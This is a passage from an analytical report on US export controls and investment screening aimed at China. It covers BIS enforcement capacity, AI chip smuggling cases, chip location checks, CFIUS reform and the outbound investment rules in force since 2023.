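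Physical inspections were also scarce. By Hull's figures, BIS handled 41,446 licenses in fiscal 2021 and completed 1,030 end-use checks, about one for every 40 licenses. In these checks, an official confirms that an item is where the buyer said it would be and that the buyer is using it as promised.

The ratio is a rough sign of how limited BIS's capacity was, but it does not measure how much cheating BIS missed. Hull's testimony describes the 41,446 as licenses "processed" in one place and "granted" in another. If the number includes refusals, BIS checked a slightly larger share of the exports it approved. The figures are also worldwide, and the rate for China may have been quite different. A few well-chosen inspections can be more useful than many random ones, and Hull did not say how many of the 1,030 inspections found a problem. The fiscal year ended in September 2021, a year before the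 chip controls began. The total also excludes smuggled shipments, because smugglers do not apply for licenses.

BIS needs the Chinese government's approval to inspect a buyer in China, and Hull described long delays. BIS responded in October 2022 with a new penalty for obstruction. If it cannot confirm that a company is genuine, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which bars the company from using exceptions to the license requirements. If the company's government keeps preventing the inspection, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. Hull and Allen both welcomed this change. It gives China a reason to let inspectors in, though the owner of a shell company can abandon it and start another.

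Allen proposed an extra $44.6 million a year for BIS:

- $25 million for technology and the staff to use it, for five years
- $18.4 million for 48 more enforcement positions
- $1.2 million for secure space where the new staff could do classified work

The enforcement positions are essential to the plan because BIS analysts were already identifying more suspicious companies than agents could inspect. Better software alone would mostly have lengthened the list of companies awaiting inspection. The $18.4 million comes to about $383,000 per position, so it presumably covers much more than salaries.

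In written testimony, Allen said that modest investments could make analysts 5 to 10 times more productive. At the hearing, he said that the investments, which would total about the price of a helicopter each year, might make them 4 to 5 times more productive. He did not explain the difference. He based the cost on similar projects at other agencies, but he did not describe a trial at BIS or say how he would measure productivity, so both figures are best read as informed guesses. Even if one of them is right, finding more shell companies would not necessarily stop proportionally more shipments.

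BIS's databases crash routinely, so it needs money for better ones whatever the multiplier. Commissioner Kimberly Glas asked why Congress had not already provided the money. Allen said that companies hire lobbyists over particular products, but no industry lobbies for BIS's budget. Hull also wanted Congress to fund BIS properly, and compared it to the Treasury Department's financial intelligence office after September 11.

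Congress kept BIS's budget at about $191 million a year from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2025, then raised it to $235 million for fiscal 2026. The $44 million increase is almost exactly what Allen had asked for, but it came three years later, when BIS had many more rules to enforce.

### Penalties, intelligence and licensing

Hull also wanted stronger deterrents for exporters. BIS could fine a company $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. It could also ban the company from exporting anything from the United States, and Hull thought BIS should do this more often. He welcomed a 2022 policy that requires companies to admit what they did when they settle a case.

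Six days after the hearing, the American disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of drives covered by the foreign direct product rule. Penalties like this give large exporters a good reason to check their customers, but they do much less to deter a shell company with no assets or a market vendor in Shenzhen.

Rasser wanted Congress to make the Commerce Department a member of the intelligence community. Commerce officials could already read much of the community's intelligence, but he said the department lacked the staff to analyze it for its own purposes. Membership would also give the department another source of funding. However, it would not provide more inspectors, and it could make decisions harder to explain to companies. Hull recalled that executives were disappointed when officials told them, "we can't tell you that."

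Commissioner Randall Schriver asked whether the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, was the right agency to administer export controls. Hull admitted the tension but thought Commerce could do the job with strong leadership. He pointed out that the State, Defense and Energy Departments also take part in the decisions. Emily Kilcrease suggested judging Commerce staff partly by the risks they prevent.

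The most ambitious proposal was to merge the State Department's licensing system for weapons with the BIS system. Because the two are separate, an exporter with a borderline product first has to find out where to apply. In fiscal 2021, BIS worked on 226 requests to settle that question, equal to only about 0.5 percent of the number of licenses. Vice Chairman Alex Wong said that 226 did not sound like many. Hull replied that a request could take months and that adversaries were probably interested in such borderline products. But he recommended only a study, because he did not know the State Department's system well. The Obama administration had started a major reform of export controls in 2009 but did not merge the two systems.

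The Commission was similarly cautious in November 2023, when it recommended only hearings on the idea. It wanted Congress to consider whether a single system would make it easier to enforce controls on particular buyers, especially in countries like China where company ownership is hard to trace. It also wanted Congress to consider the cost to industry, which technologies to include, which agency should run the system, and how to help the State Department win support from other countries. Congress has not merged the two systems.

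Merging the export control agencies would probably do little about chip smuggling. AI chips are plainly dual-use goods, so exporters already know to apply to BIS, and smugglers do not apply for licenses at all. A single agency might be better at connecting information about the same suspicious buyer, but the existing agencies could also share that information with each other.

### Smuggling since 2023

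Later criminal cases have borne out Allen's concern about shell companies. In November 2025, federal prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly used a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which prosecutors said had never handled any real estate. The next month, on the day President Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China, the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

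In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to an American server maker over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers. The defendants allegedly set out dummy servers for inspectors to see. If so, even a completed end-use check can be misleading unless the inspector tests the machines.

These cases show that agents sometimes catch smugglers, but not how many they miss. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence comes from scattered court records, news reports and market listings. Even so, the Commission's expectation that large-scale smuggling would fade looks too optimistic. The licenses that BIS approved for legal sales between December 2025 and May 2026 covered about six times as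 many chips as the middle estimate for chips smuggled in 2024.

One possible remedy is to build enforcement into the chip. Rasser told the Commission about early research on a "kill-switch" that would disable a chip used without authorization, but he said it needed much more work. Governments and companies have since paid more attention to a milder idea, checking a chip's location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away.

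The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on exported AI chips, and the Trump administration's AI plan that July recommended exploring them. Nvidia had built optional software for these checks by December. A location check could show, without an inspector's visit, that a chip sold to Malaysia had left the region. But it does not identify the person using the chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting one that is where it is supposed to be.

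A kill switch would be more powerful, but chips that had one would be harder to sell. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in its H20 chip. The company replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, since hackers could exploit them. Buyers in other countries might also hesitate to buy chips that a foreign government could turn off.

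## Screening investment into and out of the United States

A Chinese company that cannot buy or smuggle an American technology may still be able to buy a share of the American company that develops it, or build its own version with help from American investors. Emily Kilcrease, who had worked on investment policy at the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative, testified about both. She thought the U.S. government was handling Chinese investment in the United States fairly well but was much less prepared to deal with American investment in China.

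### Chinese stakes in American companies

The Treasury Secretary chairs CFIUS, a committee of government agencies. If a foreign investment creates a security risk, the committee can negotiate or impose conditions. If those would not be enough, it can recommend that the President block the deal. Most filings are voluntary, but investors file because a deal that CFIUS has cleared is generally safe from later government review.

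Until 2018, CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreign investor control of an American business. This left out most venture capital, which usually buys a minority stake. *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (Kilcrease, 2023) reports that Chinese venture investors joined 249 funding rounds for American start-ups in 2018 and put in an estimated $3.2 billion. A reform that year let CFIUS also review non-controlling stakes that give the investor an active role, such as a board seat, in a business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

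The definition of "critical technology" leaves a gap in screening because it covers only what is already on an export control list. For example, if a Chinese fund buys a minority stake and a board seat in an American AI start-up, CFIUS can review the deal only if the start-up's technology is export-controlled or the company has sensitive data or infrastructure. New technologies are the most likely to escape review, because officials have not yet worked out how to describe them for a control list.

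Kilcrease calculated that Chinese investors had taken part in U.S. AI funding rounds worth over $2 billion since the reform. That total includes other investors' money, and she could not tell how sensitive the companies were. Overall Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from $27 billion in 2016 to $294 million in 2021. The reform may have contributed, but the fall began before Congress passed it.

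Kilcrease wanted to keep investment review tied to export controls in most cases, since a single list is easier for companies to follow. She proposed adding a category to the Commerce Department's control list that would be used only for investment review. BIS could put an emerging technology there without requiring a license to export it, and CFIUS could then review minority stakes in the companies developing it. She intended the category as a backstop, to be used occasionally and only for investors from a few high-risk countries.

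Hull proposed cutting the link. He wanted foreign investors in certain sensitive sectors to send CFIUS a short filing, whatever country they came from, because Chinese owners can hide behind companies registered elsewhere. Kilcrease told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that she and Hull had independently made very similar recommendations. Both proposals address the same problem, but hers depends on BIS noticing a technology before the deal closes. His would catch more deals involving technologies BIS had missed, but it would also produce many more filings about harmless deals.

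CFIUS was already busy. Filings rose from 229 in 2018 to 436 in 2021, which Kilcrease described as nearly doubling, but 164 of the 2021 filings were short declarations, and full notices rose only from 229 to 272. Companies withdrew and refiled 63 deals in 2021, up from 8 in 2015, because they or the committee needed more time. This increase is a better sign of strain than the growth in total filings.

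CFIUS spent a lot of time protecting personal data, as in the TikTok case, because the United States had no general law protecting it. This work had little to do with foreign ownership. Kilcrease pointed out that TikTok's American competitors could legally sell very similar data abroad. In 2024 Congress partly addressed this by barring data brokers from selling sensitive personal data to companies controlled by China and three other adversaries.

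She also worried that CFIUS would drift from its purpose, and wanted Justice Department lawyers to check its decisions more often. In November 2023, the Commission instead recommended letting CFIUS review investments that could help a foreign country become technologically self-sufficient or "otherwise impair the economic competitiveness of the United States". That would close the AI start-up gap, but also let CFIUS review deals with no clear connection to security.

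More recently the government has tried to speed up reviews for investors it trusts. In February 2026 the Treasury requested comments on a "known investor" program (*Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). Kilcrease had also wanted CFIUS to review friendly investors quickly so that it could concentrate on dangerous deals.

### Why AI models are harder to control than chips

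Kilcrease used AI as an example to show why export controls and investment review might need to cover different things. A country's strength in AI depends on computing power, data and the engineers who build the models. Computing power is the easiest to control because officials can set a technical limit for chips and manufacturers can check their products against it. Much of the data is already public.

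AI models are harder to define. Hull cited phone voice assistants, which few people would want BIS to spend time on, although similar technology might one day let soldiers launch munitions by voice. He admitted he struggled to say where a control on AI should begin. When BIS asked for comments on emerging technologies in 2018, many respondents disputed that AI was an emerging technology.

Export controls could cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But Kilcrease expected many, if not all, of the most powerful models to be open for anyone to download, and American export rules generally exempt software that is already public. Developers have instead mostly kept the strongest American models closed, so controlling those is more practical than she suggested.

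The Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for chips included such a control. It restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It left out open models, much as Kilcrease would have predicted. The Trump administration dropped the system before companies had to comply.

Export controls also apply only when technology leaves a company. Kilcrease said they "cannot tell an AI company which values to have." In an investment review, officials can examine who influences the company's decisions. She worried that a start-up can get advanced capabilities cheaply by adapting another company's model, and that a foreign investor might make a start-up less willing to follow safety standards. Such influence by an investor is plausible, but she gave no example of it.

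### American money in Chinese companies

In April 2023, an American investor could legally fund a Chinese company trying to make an advanced chip, even if export controls barred American companies from selling a comparable one to China. Kilcrease thought this made little sense. She compared export controls to a stool whose three legs were controls on items, buyers and uses, and said investment controls could be the fourth.

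She wanted to restrict only "smart money", capital that comes with management expertise or other help. An experienced investor can teach a chip start-up how to run a complex supply chain, hire skilled workers and keep costs down, and export licenses don't cover such advice. She would have exempted passive capital because China has plenty of money and can easily get more elsewhere. In 2021 less than $3 billion of the $181 billion in foreign direct investment in China came from the United States, though that was an unusually low year. American venture investors, who are more likely to bring expertise, had invested more than $60 billion since 2010.

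Kilcrease had worked out much of her design with Sarah Bauerle Danzman of Indiana University. It had four main parts:

1. **Notification.** Americans would report investments in Chinese companies whose products would need export controls if they were American, and in a few other technologies. This would begin broadly because the government did not yet know enough to separate smart money from passive money.
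2. **Clear bans.** Americans could not invest in Chinese companies making anything covered by the U.S. arms embargo on China, including military and space items.
3. **Wider sanctions.** An existing program stopped Americans from trading the public securities of listed Chinese military companies. She wanted it to cover every kind of investment and more sectors, such as chips.
4. **Sector screening.** Officials would review individual deals, starting with semiconductors, and could set conditions or recommend a ban. For chips that Americans could not export to China, they would normally refuse.

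The bans and wider sanctions could come soon because they would fix obvious inconsistencies. Screening would start only once the government had the staff and information for it. She wanted the Treasury to run the system through a new office, separate from CFIUS, and wanted public consultation before any of it took effect.

Commissioner Jacob Helberg had asked Gregory Allen that morning how urgently the White House or Congress should restrict investment in China. Allen said he was not prepared to judge every detail of the restrictions, but he thought it was now "inappropriate" for American venture capitalists to make large investments in Chinese AI without some review of whether the work would support China's military or security services.

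Allen also wanted the policies to be consistent. Companies that took federal subsidies for American chip factories already had to limit their investments in China, using the same technical thresholds as the export controls, and investment screening could use those thresholds too. He said the main obstacle was capacity, since it had taken many skilled people a long time to write the chip rules, and nobody had yet done the same work for quantum computing.

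### Would other investors step in?

Kilcrease acknowledged that European or Asian investors could quickly replace American ones. If they did, the controls would hurt American firms without slowing China, so she wanted allies to adopt similar rules.

The objection is most convincing for passive money, which is why she would not have restricted it. But she said that expertise, too, "can flow easily across borders", which weakens the case for restricting investment that brings expertise unless allies do the same. Her plan works best if American investors have knowledge that others lack, and she did not measure how often they do. Allies have moved slowly. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review their investors' deals in chips, AI and quantum technology, but it did not ask them to block any.

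Kilcrease was also concerned that screening could be too broad. The research firm Rhodium Group had estimated that some proposals would cover 43 percent of U.S. investment flows into China. As an example of harmless investment, she gave a fast-food company, which has to invest in China to sell hamburgers there. The 43 percent figure is a stronger argument against broad proposals than against hers, but her notification rule could also have covered many ordinary companies, because export control lists are long.

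In its November 2023 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found existing restrictions "insufficient" to stem the flow of technology, expertise and capital into China's defense sector. Like Kilcrease, it stressed the management skills and business contacts that come with investment. It also said the government had limited information about these benefits. That supports starting with notification, but it also makes it hard to know how much the PLA had gained. None of the recommendations in the report's section on defense technology would have created outbound screening, on which the President had already acted.

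### The outbound rules since 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on outbound investment on August 9, 2023, four months after the hearing. It covered investment in chips, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The U.S. Treasury issued a final rule in October 2024, which took effect on January 2, 2025. Congress put the program into law in December 2025. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed new regulations to carry out the law (*Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, 2026). Comments are due by December 7, so the existing rule still applies.

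The order relied on an idea close to smart money, that American investment often brings "intangible benefits" that help companies succeed. This similarity does not show that the hearing influenced the order, because some members of Congress had been trying to address outbound investment since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, and the Commission had recommended restrictions before the hearing. In *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell* (2024), Harrell called the Commission "instrumental in making recommendations" on investment in both directions, but he did not say that its 2023 hearing led to the order.

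| Feature | Kilcrease's design (2023) | Executive order and rule in force | 2025 law and 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Preferably a law | Executive order | Law |
| Countries | Short list of adversaries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Adds Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, among others |
| Technologies | Those the U.S. would control for export, plus a few others | Chips, quantum, AI | Adds supercomputing and hypersonics as separate categories; Treasury would add biotechnology |
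| Notification | Broad, and first | Less sensitive chips and AI | Still required for some deals, but not for AI, which moves to a ban |
| Bans | Arms-embargoed technology | Advanced chips, nearly all quantum, some AI | Any AI system; many kinds of biotechnology |
| Listed companies | All investment in listed military companies | Bans deals that would otherwise need only notice, for several lists | Adds the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and a biotechnology list |
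| Review of individual deals | Yes, starting with chips | No | Notification and bans only |
| Passive money | Exempt | Exempts public securities and some fund stakes | Excludes stock purchases and many other financial investments |

The Treasury followed Kilcrease's advice on procedure fairly closely. Before the rule took effect, it published a draft for public comment, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024). It also runs the program separately from CFIUS, although the Office of Investment Security handles both.

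The biggest difference is that the government does not review each deal in advance. Investors must decide for themselves whether a deal is legal, and if it requires notification, they can report it up to 30 days after it closes. This takes far fewer officials than her sector screening would have, but it does not let them approve a borderline deal with conditions, such as keeping the investor off the board. The bans also took effect on the same day as the notification requirement, so the Treasury could not use what it learned from the notifications to design the bans.

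The U.S. Treasury received about 100 notifications in about 21 months, or roughly five a month. The low number could mean that Americans had mostly stopped making such investments, that the rule covered few of them, or that some investors did not report. The total alone does not show which of these matters most. The Treasury says it has been watching for deals that investors failed to report or that may have been illegal.

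The present rule for AI depends on both how the buyer will use a system and how much computing power was used to train it. An investment requires notification if training used more than 10^23 operations and is banned if it used more than 10^25, or more than 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The base model of DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each word fragment it processes, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per fragment, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. On computing power alone, an American could have invested in DeepSeek as long as they told the Treasury.

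The proposed rule would remove this leeway. It would ban covered investments in Chinese developers of any AI system, which the Treasury now calls a "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) called the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that had mostly been relaxed about technology controls. A simple ban is easier to understand than a threshold and harder to design around, but it treats a company making harmless software much like one training a frontier model.

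The proposed ban would affect biotechnology even more, because it covers companies that use biological systems to make pharmaceuticals or biofuels, not just toxins or explosives. When Helberg pressed the policy panel for examples of useful trade in sensitive technology, Kilcrease said she would "happily import" a Chinese capability that cured cancer. The proposal would still let Americans buy such a drug, but it could stop them from investing in the company developing it.

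Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude stock purchases. Passive American investors could therefore keep buying Alibaba shares on an exchange, which fits Kilcrease's view that money without expertise does little for China.

The proposal fits less well with American chip policy and could reverse the mismatch that Kilcrease described. It could ban Americans from funding a new AI venture by Alibaba or Tencent even though BIS has approved sales of advanced chips to both companies.
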